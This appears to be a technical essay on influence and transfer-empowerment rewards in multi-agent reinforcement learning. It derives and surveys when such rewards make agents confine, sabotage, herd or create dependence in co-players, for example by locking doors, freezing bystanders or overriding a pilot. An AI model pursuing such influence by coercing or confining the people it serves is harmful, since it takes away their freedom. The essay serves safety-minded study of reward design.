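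Jaques and colleagues plot the influence reward over one run of Box Trapped. The reward spikes on the second step, when the agent opens the box. Most of the agent's other actions make little difference to a co-player in a box, so opening it has an unusually large influence.

The unlimited supply of apples also matters. The freed co-player takes nothing from the agent, which loses only the time it spends opening the box. If the supply were limited, the agent would have had to weigh the influence reward against the apples it would lose to a competitor.

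### What the key is worth

The analysis of the same scene changes when capacity is the measure. In a hypothetical version, the co-player is locked in one of eight cells and the agent holds the key. If the agent leaves the door locked, the co-player stays in its cell. If the agent opens it, the co-player is equally likely to end up in any of the eight cells, including its own.

The door is the same kind of channel as the charger. If the agent keeps the door locked, the co-player always stays in its cell, and if the agent opens it, the co-player is still there one time in eight. Setting $q = 1/8$ in the charger formula gives 0.72 bits. The agent reaches this maximum by opening the door about 45% of the time, which gives a variety of 2.07 bits and a remainder of 1.35 bits. If the freed co-player always left its cell, the key would be worth a full bit.

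The agent has these 0.72 bits as long as it holds the key, whether or not it uses the key. If opening the door breaks the lock and the agent has no other way to affect the co-player, its transfer empowerment drops to 0 bits when it opens the door and stays there. Over 100 steps, an agent that keeps the door locked then collects 72 bits of reward, while one that opens it on the second step collects about 1.4.

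An agent rewarded only for transfer empowerment would therefore keep the co-player locked up, with the door as its lever.

### Why the influence reward favoured opening

The two rewards are closely related, even though they can favor different actions. Jaques and colleagues prove that the influence reward, averaged over the agent's actions, equals the mutual information between what the agent does and how the co-player responds. They reward each action separately to make it easier for the agent to learn which of its actions have an effect.

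But the reward for a single action also depends on how often the agent takes it. The values below come from applying the same formula to the eight cells, using the co-player's position instead of its next action.

| How often the agent opens the door | Reward for opening | Reward for leaving it locked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.55 | 0.13 |
| 45% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 2.23 |

Opening the door earns far more than leaving it locked when the agent rarely opens it. If the agent nearly always opens it, leaving it locked earns more, because that is now the choice that makes the co-player's position unexpected. At the mix of the two choices that achieves capacity, each earns 0.72 bits.

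A reward for realised influence therefore encourages an agent to open a door that is usually shut, but also to shut one that is usually open. Suppose the co-player is free to leave its cell and one in ten of the agent's actions locks it in. Locking it in would then earn 2.23 bits, and leaving it free would earn 0.04. In Box Trapped the door started shut, so the unusual action, opening it, helped the co-player. Jaques and colleagues did not test the reverse case, in which the agent could shut a free co-player in the box. They warn that an agent may be able to influence another non-cooperatively, and that the outcome may depend on the environment and on the balance between the two rewards.

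### If the door can be locked again

The case for keeping the door locked depended on the assumptions that opening it is irreversible and that the agent has no influence outside. The next table gives the agent's transfer empowerment over one step when each assumption is relaxed.

| Situation | Transfer empowerment |
|---|---|
| Co-player locked in, agent holds the key | 0.72 |
| Door open for good, agent has no other influence | 0 |
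| Co-player outside, agent can still open and shut the door | 0.07 |
| Co-player free, agent can lock it into whichever cell it is in | 0.72 |
| Door open for good, co-player goes to the cell where the agent lights a lamp nine times out of ten | 2.25 |

An ordinary door that locks again helps the agent little. Once the co-player is outside, shutting the door only keeps it out of one cell, which is worth 0.07 bits. Since the co-player might stay in its cell when the door opens, the agent can expect about 0.15 bits on the next step, much less than 0.72. The agent would do better to keep the door locked or, if the co-player had already got out, to wait until it wandered back in.

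Opening the door reduces the agent's transfer empowerment unless the agent can lock the co-player in again anywhere. If it can, its transfer empowerment stays the same, so an agent rewarded only for transfer empowerment is indifferent between keeping the co-player locked up and letting it out.

The lamp gives the agent a reason to open the door. If the agent looks only one step ahead, opening the door raises its score from 0.72 bits to 2.25. If the co-player's mistakes are spread evenly over the other seven cells, opening it still raises the score as long as the co-player follows the lamp more than about 54% of the time.

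A longer horizon reverses this. With two steps, the agent can open the door on the first and use the lamp on the second, so its score includes the lamp's effect even while the door is locked. It can also leave the door locked, which is certain to keep the co-player in its cell, whereas the lamp sends the co-player to that cell only nine times out of ten. The agent therefore scores 2.36 bits with the door locked and 2.25 with it open. With a perfectly reliable lamp, it would score 3 bits either way.

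So the more far-sighted agent keeps the co-player locked up, because being able to let it out counts as much as letting it out. The agent will open the door only if waiting would leave it worse off, for example because the key might break.

### Influence in games with apples

Box Trapped was only a small check that the reward worked. Jaques and colleagues ran their main experiments in two games for five agents, each of which earns a point for every apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and agents can't collect apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick them too quickly. Agents with the influence reward earned more as a group than agents without it, and they beat the previous best group scores of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest.

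One influencer in Cleanup moved only when it was going after an apple, so the others could tell from its movements whether there were apples they couldn't see. It gained influence by being informative, without restraining anyone.

Agents in the games could coerce each other by firing a beam, which took 1 point from the shooter and 50 from any agent it hit. Heavy use of the beam would have sharply reduced the group's score, so the high scores suggest that the influencers did not rely on it.

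However, the group's score is an imperfect measure of help. In Harvest, it can rise when one agent fails to collect any apples, because it is then easier for the others to harvest sustainably. Jaques and colleagues excluded such runs and also calculated a version of the score that penalises inequality. The influence agents still scored higher on that version.

In a second experiment, the agents could send each other symbols, and the influence reward went to the part of each agent that chose the symbols. In the best-performing setting in Cleanup, this part got no reward for apples, so it learned to communicate only from the influence its symbols had on other agents. The part that chose the agent's movements was trained only on apples, so a listener had no reason to respond to a message that did not help it find apples.

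Jaques and colleagues argue that this rules out the non-cooperative influence they had warned of. In 100 runs of each game with different settings, agents that were influenced more also tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits their argument, but agents that learn well might simply be better at both using messages and collecting apples.

The listener is protected here because it can ignore the speaker and look for apples itself. It also meets the same speakers repeatedly, so a speaker that misleads it loses influence. Jaques and colleagues note that this may not hold in a single encounter. It also would not hold for Oberman's driver, who has stopped checking the directions.

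### Potential influence in trained agents

Tessa van der Heiden and colleagues trained agents on a form of transfer empowerment in which the channel ends at the co-player's next action. Their 2020 paper, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, compared it with MADDPG, a standard multi-agent method, and with the influence reward from Box Trapped. All the agents also earned a shared task reward.

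In one task, a speaker had only five symbols to guide a listener to one of six landmarks, past obstacles that the listener couldn't see. In another, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks.

| Result | MADDPG | Influence reward | Transfer empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener reaches the target | 40.5% | 31.5% | 61.1% |
| Listener hits an obstacle | 49.4% | 51.2% | 31.1% |
| Three agents cover three landmarks | 80.5% | 61.9% | 89.9% |

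With three landmarks, three symbols and no obstacles, the listener reached the target about as often with transfer empowerment (91.1%) as with MADDPG alone (92%). The extra reward helped when the listener had to respond closely to a changing signal.

Van der Heiden and colleagues preferred potential influence because a reward for realised influence can stop an agent from settling on the best action. With transfer empowerment, a speaker can send the right symbol every time and still score highly, as long as the listener would have responded differently to another symbol.

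The comparison in the 2022 paper *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation of Transfer Empowerment* is harder to interpret, because transfer empowerment was added to a centralised training method while the influence reward was used with a decentralised one. The listener trained with the influence reward ended up furthest from the target in all three tasks, although it hit the fewest obstacles in the hardest task. Some of the gap may come from the training method.

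Locking a co-player in also doesn't change a reward based on influence over the co-player's actions, as long as the co-player's responses stay equally reliable. A prisoner who raises the left or right hand on command gives the guard 1 bit of influence over actions, and so does a free person who does the same. Transfer empowerment to the co-player's position would differ between the two cases.

### Why a shared reward opens doors

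Van der Heiden and colleagues rely on the shared task reward to select reactions that are good for the team. A simple calculation shows how this works with the locked door.

Suppose the co-player would collect one apple per step if it were free, and the agent would lose its 0.72 bits of transfer empowerment per step by opening the door. If each agent is rewarded only for its own apples, the agent gains nothing from the co-player's freedom and keeps the door locked, however little weight transfer empowerment has. If the two share the reward for apples, transfer empowerment still favours keeping the door locked, but the agent opens it for the shared reward unless a bit of transfer empowerment is worth more to it than about 1.4 apples.

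*Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (2019) includes a task with a door. Two agents start in the same room and earn a team reward of 1,000 only when both have reached the next room. The door is open only while an agent stands on a switch, so one agent has to hold it open for the other. Each room has a switch, so the first agent through can then hold the door open for the second.

The paper tests two intrinsic rewards on this task and three others, including one in which agents push a heavy box together. The first rewards an agent for its effect on its co-player's next state. The second also takes into account how much that effect is worth to the co-player. Both improved the team's performance.

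In this environment, an agent holding the door open could step off the switch at any time, so it has influence over the co-player while it is helping. Neither agent can earn the team reward alone, so leaving the other behind is never worthwhile.

Unlike transfer empowerment, the first reward takes the co-player's current state and action as given. It measures how much the other agent adds to the prediction of what happens next. On the ring of eight cells, an agent using all eight pushes equally often would score 3 bits however many moves the co-player had, so it would gain nothing by taking any of them away.

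### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The closest recent test, *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), measures the influence an agent's action actually has on its teammates' future states. It uses a learned model of the environment to predict what will happen to the teammates over the next few steps, then repeats the prediction with the agent's action replaced by alternatives (64 in the main experiments). It rewards the agent according to how far apart the predicted futures are.

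They also acknowledge that a large effect can be harmful. In their example, one of two predators chasing prey forces the other off a good route. To avoid rewarding this, they multiply the influence reward by a factor between 0 and 1, which is low when the team's prospects get worse.

In a predator-and-prey task, removing the factor reduced the average score from 57.6 to 47.3. On three maps from the strategy game StarCraft, it reduced the average win rate from 88.8% to 84.4%. Even so, agents with the unfiltered influence reward won more often than those trained with a standard method and no influence reward, which won 75.6%. But the agents in these experiments shared a task reward, which already discouraged them from getting in each other's way.

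The horizon made an even bigger difference than the filter. The full method won 82.5% of its StarCraft games when it looked one step ahead, 88.8% at three steps, and only 68.2% at ten, which was less than the method with no influence reward. At ten steps, the learned model's predictions no longer separated actions with large effects from actions with small ones, so the agents were rewarded for influence they did not have.

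*CARGO* (2026) takes a similar approach to cooperative driving. It combines an agent's influence on another's next action with an estimate of how much that action benefits the team.

*PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested the influence reward without a shared task reward. Each of four agents could consume items from its own supply or explore, which gave no immediate reward but could increase production for everyone. Agents rewarded for both curiosity and influencing each other through messages explored the most, and they earned more as a group than agents rewarded for curiosity alone.

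In another version, each agent's reward for influence was multiplied by the reward of the agent it influenced. The group earned the most in this version, but two agents did most of the exploring while the other two mainly consumed. Kölle and colleagues describe this as specialisation. The experiment could not test for confinement, because agents could only consume, explore or do nothing, and none of these actions could shut another agent in.

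## Which features of an environment make coercion pay better than help?

Kölle and colleagues' agents could not confine each other. In a richer environment, an agent may be able either to help its co-player or to coerce it by confining it, cutting off its outside options or threatening to withdraw something it needs. The ring of eight cells gives a simple rule for whether help or coercion earns more transfer empowerment.

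### Room and freedom

On a ring of $n$ cells, an agent that can push the co-player to any cell has $\log_2 n - H(B)$ bits, where $H(B)$ is the entropy of the co-player's own move. If the agent changes the ring, the co-player's freedom or both, its reward changes by

$$\Delta C = \Delta \log_2 n - \Delta H(B).$$

When the co-player picks from $k$ moves with equal odds, $C = \log_2(n/k)$, so $C$ depends only on the number of cells per free move. Helping the co-player raises $C$ if the number of cells grows by a larger factor than the number of free moves does, and restraining the co-player raises $C$ if the number of free moves shrinks by a larger factor than the number of cells does.

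| Situation | Cells | Free moves | Transfer empowerment | Co-player's own empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Help that adds cells and free moves | 16 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Help that adds only cells | 16 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Restraint on the whole ring | 8 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Restraint that also closes half the ring | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Doubling the cells from 8 to 16 adds 1 bit to the reward, because the agent can put the co-player in twice as many places. Raising the co-player's free moves from 2 to 8 subtracts 2 bits. The first kind of help does both, so it cuts the reward from 2 bits to 1. If the free moves stay at 2, the reward rises to 3 bits. The co-player is then like a passenger whose ferry adds new ports. The ferry can take the passenger to more places, but the passenger still has no boat.

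Full restraint on the original ring also earns 3 bits, so the agent would be indifferent between restraint and adding cells. The agent earns the least from the kind of help that most increases the co-player's empowerment.

The rule assumes that the agent pushes without knowing the co-player's move, that the push does not affect that move, and that nothing else disturbs the outcome. It measures influence one step ahead, with a sensor that registers only which cell the co-player is in. It also assumes that the agent can still push the co-player to any cell after the change. If the agent can still push by only 0 to 7 cells on the ring of 16, it has 2.16 bits instead of 3 when the co-player can stay put or move one cell, and 0.88 bits instead of 1 when the co-player can move by 0 to 7 cells. Adding room for the co-player therefore gives the agent little extra influence unless the agent can also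 push farther.

### Loans, gifts and other suppliers

The help that cut the reward to 1 bit was permanent. Suppose instead that the agent decides each round whether to open the eight extra cells and the extra moves, and that the co-player starts each round in the original eight cells. The agent's reward is then 2.32 bits, more than it had without helping. The agent can still bring about four non-overlapping results with the extension shut, and it can bring about a fifth by opening the extension and pushing the co-player to the far side. Five such results give $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits.

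This advantage is general because an agent that gains a new action and keeps its old ones, with the same effects, can always ignore the new one, so its capacity cannot fall. A permanent gift removes the old actions, here the pushes that worked while the co-player had only two free moves. The agent therefore does better to lend help than to give it permanently, just as the jailer's key was valuable only while the jailer could still keep the door shut.

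Knowledge is especially hard to take back. A tutor that can teach a co-player any one of eight tricks, or none, has 3.17 bits of influence over what the co-player will know after the lesson. Once the co-player knows all eight, that influence falls to 0 bits unless the tutor has something new to teach.

A co-player's outside options can lead an agent to either sabotage them or offer better service, depending on whether the agent can reach those options. In the charger example, removing a rival source that worked half the time raised the agent's score from 0.32 bits to 1. If the agent can't reach the rival source, it can instead offer something that source lacks, such as a fast charge that puts the co-player in a third state it cannot otherwise reach. This raises the score to 1.17 bits, more than sabotage would have earned.

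An agent that can both serve and sabotage scores 1.58 bits. Better service reduces the gain from sabotage from about 0.7 bits to about 0.4, but does not remove it. A co-player is safest when it has alternatives that the agent cannot interfere with.

### Strength and resistance

Shah and colleagues provide the clearest simulation of how relative strength matters. They linked two pendulums and rewarded each for its own empowerment, measured 1.3 seconds ahead. They adjusted each pendulum's mix of actions in turn until neither could gain by changing its mix alone.

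Unequal turning forces tended to let one agent dominate the other, while similar forces could let both stand. When the maximum force was below about 0.5 in the simulation's units, neither agent stood up when acting on its own reward.

When one pendulum maximised the other's empowerment instead, greater strength let it help an even weaker pendulum get up. A difference in strength alone therefore does not lead to coercion.

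To estimate what transfer empowerment would do, take the influence that Shah and colleagues treat as interference and make it the signal. In a simplified version, with the co-player's angle as a single number and small movements, the capacity is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{P_A}{P_B + N}\right).$$

Here $P_A$ and $P_B$ measure how much the agent and the co-player can each vary the co-player's angle, and $N$ is the noise in the sensor. Suppose $P_A$ is 15 and $N$ is 1. The agent scores 1.85 bits with a weak co-player ($P_B = 0.25$), 1 bit if $P_B$ is 4, and 0.48 bits if the co-player is as strong as the agent ($P_B = 15$). Suppressing the co-player's own movement would raise the score to 2 bits in all three cases, as long as the tendon still worked as before.

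The agent has little to gain by restraining a weak co-player and a lot to gain by restraining a strong one, but a strong one is harder to restrain. This suggests, though nobody has tested it, that coercion should bring the most reward when the co-player is strong enough to disturb the agent's control but too weak to prevent restraint.

Restraining a co-player can lower the agent's score if the co-player resists. In the earlier ring of eight cells, the agent scores 2 bits when the co-player either stays put or moves one cell. Suppose the agent tries to hold it still, but it sometimes breaks loose and then moves 0 to 7 cells at random. If it breaks loose more than about 16% of the time, the agent would have scored higher by leaving it alone. The threshold is about 43% for a co-player that originally chose among four moves. If the co-player already used all eight moves, struggling could not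 make it less predictable, so even an unreliable hold would raise the score.

Restraint may also use energy, take time or cause damage. An agent rewarded only for transfer empowerment ignores these effects unless they reduce what it can later do to the co-player. Another reward may penalize them. On the ring, restraint adds at most $H(B)$ bits, so it is not worthwhile if the penalty exceeds the value of those bits to the agent. When the agent can already mostly predict the co-player's moves, $H(B)$ is small, so even a small penalty can protect the co-player.

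### Narrow passages and scarce resources

If a co-player always goes through the only doorway when it can, an agent that can block the doorway has 1 bit of control over which side the co-player ends up on. If there is a second doorway that the agent cannot reach, the agent has 0 bits, assuming that only the side counts. Similarly, an agent that can take the only ladder controls whether the co-player can climb, but it loses that control if there are two ladders and it can carry only one. Bottlenecks and scarcity therefore favour coercion, and an agent rewarded for control has a reason not to relieve them.

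The closest experiment, in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), used different rewards. It placed an assistant, its user and a bystander on five-by-five grids. The user and the bystander were programs that took the shortest path to their own goals. The assistant could move boxes that blocked their way, and it learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to help the user reach an inferred goal. It received no reward for influencing the bystander.

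Yang and colleagues compared each trained assistant with one that acted at random. They counted a bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment over an episode with the trained assistant than with the random one. They ran this comparison on 400 generated layouts, 100 for each set of powers.

| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
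|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The full range of 27–96% therefore covers two objectives, and the range was 27–56% when the assistant was rewarded for its user's empowerment. Results under the two objectives differed significantly only for the two more powerful kinds of assistant. A more powerful assistant did not always make things worse for the bystander, and Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

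In one of the layouts where the bystander lost the most, an assistant that could only push ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the assistant arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it, though not in every training run. A third assistant left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it would not have helped the user.

Yang and colleagues explain these losses with a theorem about actions that benefit the user at the bystander's expense. The bystander ends up with less empowerment if the assistant takes such actions more often than the random assistant does and the resulting losses outweigh the bystander's gains elsewhere. Closing a bottleneck is such an action if it gives the user more control and the bystander less.

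An agent rewarded for transfer empowerment to the bystander would have a more direct reason to seek out the gap, because it could control the bystander by stepping in and out of it. It would have no such reason to stand on the bystander's goal permanently unless it could change where the bystander went by moving away.

The percentages do not measure how much empowerment the bystanders lost. The generator also placed boxes around the user at the start, so the user was likely to need help in these layouts. A person might learn to avoid the assistant, but the bystander did not.

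Changing the assistant's reward avoided some of the bystander's loss of empowerment. In a further test with 110 layouts, Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached its goal less often, so the user's and the bystander's interests conflicted at least to some extent.

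### When agents gain together

Agents that share an environment and each maximise their own empowerment do not always have to compete. Capdepuy's work, as Salge and colleagues summarise it, includes cases where one agent can gain only at the other's expense, as in a zero-sum game, and cases where selfish behaviour gives all the agents high empowerment. In other cases, the agents' strategies settle into a more complicated balance. Salge and colleagues note that no full formal account yet explains which environments produce which result.

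Small details of an environment can decide whether agents interfere with each other. On Capdepuy and colleagues' row of tiles, two agents had less combined capacity when they were close together, but only if staying put was one of their available actions. Without that option, their combined capacity was 2 bits at every distance, and neither agent's choices reduced the other's capacity. This held even when they touched and could block each other, because each could still select between different sets of joint positions.

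Transfer empowerment changes what the agents have to gain. Suppose the rewarded agent stands directly left of a co-player, and each must try to step left or right. If the co-player steps right, the agent cannot affect where it goes. If the co-player tries to step left, it succeeds when the agent also steps left, but the agent blocks it by stepping right. The agent has half a bit of transfer empowerment if the co-player chooses at random, a full bit if the co-player always tries to go left, and none if it always goes right.

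If the two agents were far enough apart, the rewarded agent would have 0 bits of transfer empowerment over one step, so its only source of reward is being able to block the co-player. An agent rewarded for transfer empowerment may therefore have a reason to get in the way even in an environment where selfish agents coexist comfortably.

Help can give an agent more control than coercion when an outcome requires both agents. In another of Capdepuy and colleagues' examples, each agent chooses 0 or 1. If they choose the same number, that number is the result, and otherwise the result is random. The agent has 0.19 bits of control over the result if the co-player chooses at random, 0.32 bits if the co-player is forced always to choose 0, and 1 bit if the co-player copies the agent's choice.

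Coordinating with the co-player earns the agent more than restraining it in tasks where the two must match their actions, such as when two robots have to pull in the same direction to move something heavy. To coordinate, the co-player needs to see the agent's choice or share a signal with it. The agent gains just as much if the co-player copies it out of fear, so this feature favours an active co-player but doesn't guarantee a willing one.

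### Predictability and the choice of state

Giving the co-player more freedom can raise or lower the agent's reward, depending on how well the agent can predict the co-player's choice. The help that expanded the ring to 16 cells and raised the co-player's free moves to 8 cut the reward from 2 bits to 1. If the agent can tell in advance which half of those eight moves the co-player will choose from, the reward returns to 2 bits. It rises to 3 bits if the agent can narrow the choice to two moves, and to 4 if it knows the exact move.

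Yang and colleagues' results on freezing may illustrate the effect of unpredictability. When the assistant pursued the user's inferred goal, giving it the power to freeze the bystander raised the rate of disempowerment from 58% to 96%. In the layout they examined, the assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise, which freezing removed.

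The rate did not rise when the assistant was rewarded for the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment calculation already assumes the bystander moves at random, so the assistant has less reason to stop it. This explanation does not fit the ring, where an agent that expects random moves gains by preventing them. The method of estimating empowerment may also have mattered, because it moved everyone, including the user, at random after the user's first action. Freezing the bystander would therefore have left much of the noise in place.

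A designer can remove the agent's incentive to restrain the co-player by choosing what counts as the co-player's state. Suppose the agent can show the co-player one of four colours. If only the colour in the co-player's sensor counts, the agent has 2 bits of control however freely the co-player moves, so it gains nothing by confining the co-player. If only position counts, showing colours gives the agent no control unless the co-player reacts to them. If both count and the co-player ignores the colours, the agent has 2 bits from the colours plus whatever control it has over position, so it has the same incentive to confine the co-player as when only position counts.

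A richer sensor therefore gives an agent harmless ways to earn reward, but these may not replace the harmful ones. Salge and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an agent's sensor records every action it has taken. Every sequence of actions then produces a different sensor state, so empowerment is the same everywhere and cannot guide the agent's choices. Similarly, if the co-player's sensor recorded every action the agent took, transfer empowerment would be the same whether the agent helped or coerced the co-player.

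Shah and colleagues also found that the choice of sensor can matter in a group. They simulated a flock of 125 agents that normally line up with their neighbours, and rewarded each for control over its own heading. The flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In an earlier model, agents that tried to keep many different views within reach flocked together. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the sensor's effect.

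### How far ahead the agent looks

It matters both how far ahead an agent measures its influence and how many steps of reward it adds up when it plans. Yang and colleagues' assistants, for example, measured empowerment over three steps but learned to increase its discounted total over 50-step episodes.

Patient planning can favour help that takes time. Suppose an agent on the ring can either restrain the co-player at once, which earns 3 bits per step, or spend five steps extending the ring. It earns nothing during those five steps, but afterwards the ring has 32 cells and the co-player has two free moves, which earns the agent 4 bits per step. Extending the ring earns more only if the agent plans for more than 20 steps. Once the ring is finished, the agent could still raise its reward to 5 bits per step by restraining the co-player. Patience also makes slow sabotage worthwhile, such as disabling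 several chargers when only the last one brings a large gain.

A longer horizon has mixed effects too. When a co-player's random moves add up over time and the agent cannot adjust, restraining the co-player becomes more valuable. But if the horizon is long enough for the agent to undo either choice, the two choices can become equally valuable. In Salge and colleagues' example of a maze with 100 cells, an agent that looks far enough ahead to reach any cell from any other has the same empowerment wherever it stands, $\log_2 100$ or 6.64 bits.

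By the same reasoning, an agent would be indifferent between first locking up its co-player and first freeing it if it could do either at any time within its horizon and bring about the same final states in both cases.

### More than one co-player

With several co-players, the incentive depends on how the designer combines their states. Suppose each of $m$ co-players stands on its own ring of eight cells. One push moves them all by the same distance, and each then adds 0 or 1 cells at random. An observer who sees all their positions can work out the push exactly unless every co-player happened to make the same move. If the agent's reward is its influence over the whole set of positions, it is

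$$C = 3 - 2^{1-m}.$$

The agent has 2 bits with one co-player, 2.5 with two and 2.94 with five. Restraint could raise each figure to 3, so it would add only 0.06 bits with five co-players. Several co-players together can reveal the agent's influence reliably even when no single one does.

If the designer instead adds up a separate score for each co-player, the agent gets 10 bits from five co-players and could raise the total to 15 by restraining them all. The gain grows with each additional co-player, so fencing in the whole group could be worth the effort even if holding them one at a time would not be.

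Co-players may also disturb each other. Suppose the agent is rewarded for influence over one co-player, and another co-player randomly moves that one by 0 or 1 cells. The agent's score falls from 2 bits to 1.5, and keeping the two co-players apart brings it back to 2. The agent could therefore have a reason to isolate a co-player, even if it isn't rewarded for influence over the others.

In a large group, the agent may only be able to influence those nearby. In Shah and colleagues' flock, influence between agents in the closest distance band was on average about 700 times as strong as in the next band. Helping one agent can also restrict many others. When the researchers made the rest of a flock of 100 maximise one leader's empowerment, the leader gained control over its own heading. It moved in the opposite direction to the others, which lined up with each other and gave up their own freedom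 of direction.

Co-players that act together might be able to resist restraint or share outside options, as the weaker participants did when they formed coalitions in the bargaining experiments. No experiment has tested whether an agent rewarded for transfer empowerment would respond by offering more help or by trying to divide the co-players.

The table lists the predicted effects for an agent rewarded only for transfer empowerment. "Derived" means the prediction follows from a calculation under stated assumptions. The simulations all used other rewards.

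| Feature | Predicted effect | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Help that can be withdrawn | Lending pays better than a permanent gift of freedom | Derived |
| Outside options | Sabotage pays if the agent can reach them; better service pays if it cannot | Derived |
| Relative strength | Restraint gains most from a strong co-player that the agent can still overpower | Derived; Shah and colleagues simulated dominance with rewards for own empowerment |
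| Cost and resistance | Both make restraint pay less, unless the agent ignores the cost | Derived |
| Bottlenecks and scarce resources | Controlling access pays better than widening it | Derived; Yang and colleagues simulated bystanders' losses with rewards for helping a user |
| Results that require both agents | Coordination pays better than holding the co-player still | Derived |
| Predictable co-player | Giving it freedom costs less | Derived; Yang and colleagues' freezing results fit only in part |
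| What counts as its state | Restraint pays if position counts; signals are enough if only messages count | Derived |
| Longer horizon or planning | Mixed: slow help and slow sabotage can both become worthwhile | Derived |
| More co-players | Restraint gains less if the agent is scored on their joint state, more if it is scored on each separately | Derived |
| Co-players that can join forces | Unclear: more help, or attempts to divide them | Untested |

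## Can the reward be changed so that help wins?

A designer can choose the reward, but often not the environment or the co-player's habits. A safe reward would have to remove the incentives for confinement, herding and induced dependence, and most proposals remove only one or two of these.

### Turning the channel around

Salge and Polani would reward the agent for reverse transfer empowerment, which is the co-player's influence over the agent. One reason is that control over shared variables is limited. Another is that a robot can adjust its own reactions but not a person's. They add that people should not have to become more predictable to suit a robot.

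In their simulations of a robot that switches off near a person and another that copies a person's movements, this reward is highest where the person can affect the robot. They note that transfer empowerment in either direction can make a companion follow someone, so reversing the direction keeps that benefit.

The reversed reward removes the direct gain from herding. Capacity depends on everything the co-player could do, so the agent gains nothing by making the co-player more obedient.

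Confinement is harder to rule out because the reward depends on how consistently the agent responds, not on whether the co-player welcomes the response. Suppose a room has four exits. An agent acting as a doorman goes to whichever exit the co-player approaches and opens it, while an agent acting as a guard goes there and blocks it. In both cases the agent's position reveals which exit the co-player chose, so both score 2 bits.

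The agent also loses its reward if the co-player leaves. Suppose the co-player has four gestures, the agent responds differently to each, and the co-player would leave halfway through a ten-step episode by a door the agent cannot use. The agent collects 10 bits if it lets the co-player go and 20 if it locks the door. Keeping the only charger in the room could have the same effect. A patient agent may therefore confine its co-player or make it dependent just to stay under the co-player's influence.

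Salge and Polani combine the reversed channel with a reward for the person's own empowerment, which distinguishes the doorman from the guard. If the only outcome counted is which exit the person uses, the person has 2 bits of empowerment with the doorman and 0 with the guard.

### Rewarding the co-player's own options

On the ring of eight cells, the agent gained one bit of transfer empowerment for every bit of freedom it took from the co-player. Rewarding the agent for the co-player's own empowerment turns that gain into a loss. This kind of reward also helped the weaker pendulum stand up in Shah and colleagues' simulation.

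*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) added a bonus for a person's empowerment to an assistant's ordinary reward. In the first test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks but did not know where the person wanted to go. When the person was boxed in at the centre, the assistant helped them reach their goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average.

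An assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates also succeeded every time, in only 2.57 steps, when the true goal was one of the two. When it was not, the success rate fell to 55%. The assistant sometimes put a block on the true goal, and the person then waited beside it, giving the assistant no further clues.

Du and colleagues also had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a copilot. Calculating empowerment was too slow for this, so they gave the copilot a bonus for the spread of final positions over ten random continuations. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one that lacked the bonus. When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, which keeps the craft under control but prevents the landing the pilot wants.

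Rewarding a helper for another agent's options can even lead it to confine that agent. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, rewarded a helper for the number of states another agent could reach within a set number of steps, or for the entropy of those states. In one grid, the other agent's target lay in a dead end. Helpers that measured options over a short horizon but gave substantial weight to later rewards blocked the entrance, because the other agent would have had fewer options inside. Helpers that measured options over a longer horizon kept out of the way.

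The entropy version rewards the helper for the uncertainty about the future state that remains once the helper's actions are known. Transfer empowerment subtracts this same quantity, so an agent rewarded for influence would try to eliminate it. But this uncertainty also includes chance, so a slippery floor can count as extra choice.

Herding can also survive this change, because a helper may steer its co-player towards places with many options when the co-player wants something that would leave it with fewer. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant should not discourage them from having the child.

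### Options that vanish with the helper

Dependence is the hardest of the three problems to fix by changing the reward, because these rewards usually count the options the other agent has while the helper is present. In another of Franzmeyer and colleagues' grids, a door stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. Some helpers learned to stand there, and the other agent reached its target. The reward counted the extra states the other agent could reach, but didn't account for the fact that it would lose them if the helper stepped off.

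Myers and colleagues reward an assistant for the mutual information between a person's current action and later states, given how both of them actually behave. They tested this reward in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner trained to imitate people. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91.3 points, compared with 69.3 when the assistant acted at random and 39.2 when it tried to infer the partner's reward. The assistant sometimes waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although another pot was nearly full. The partner's action had a larger effect on later states only because the assistant responded to it.

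A small example shows what such a reward leaves out. A co-player can walk to four places, and a helper with a cart can take it to any of 16 places, including those four, when it asks.

| Situation | Co-player's options with the helper | Co-player's options without the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Cart available, footpaths open | 16 places, 4 bits | 4 places, 2 bits |
| Cart available, footpaths gone | 16 places, 4 bits | 1 place, 0 bits |

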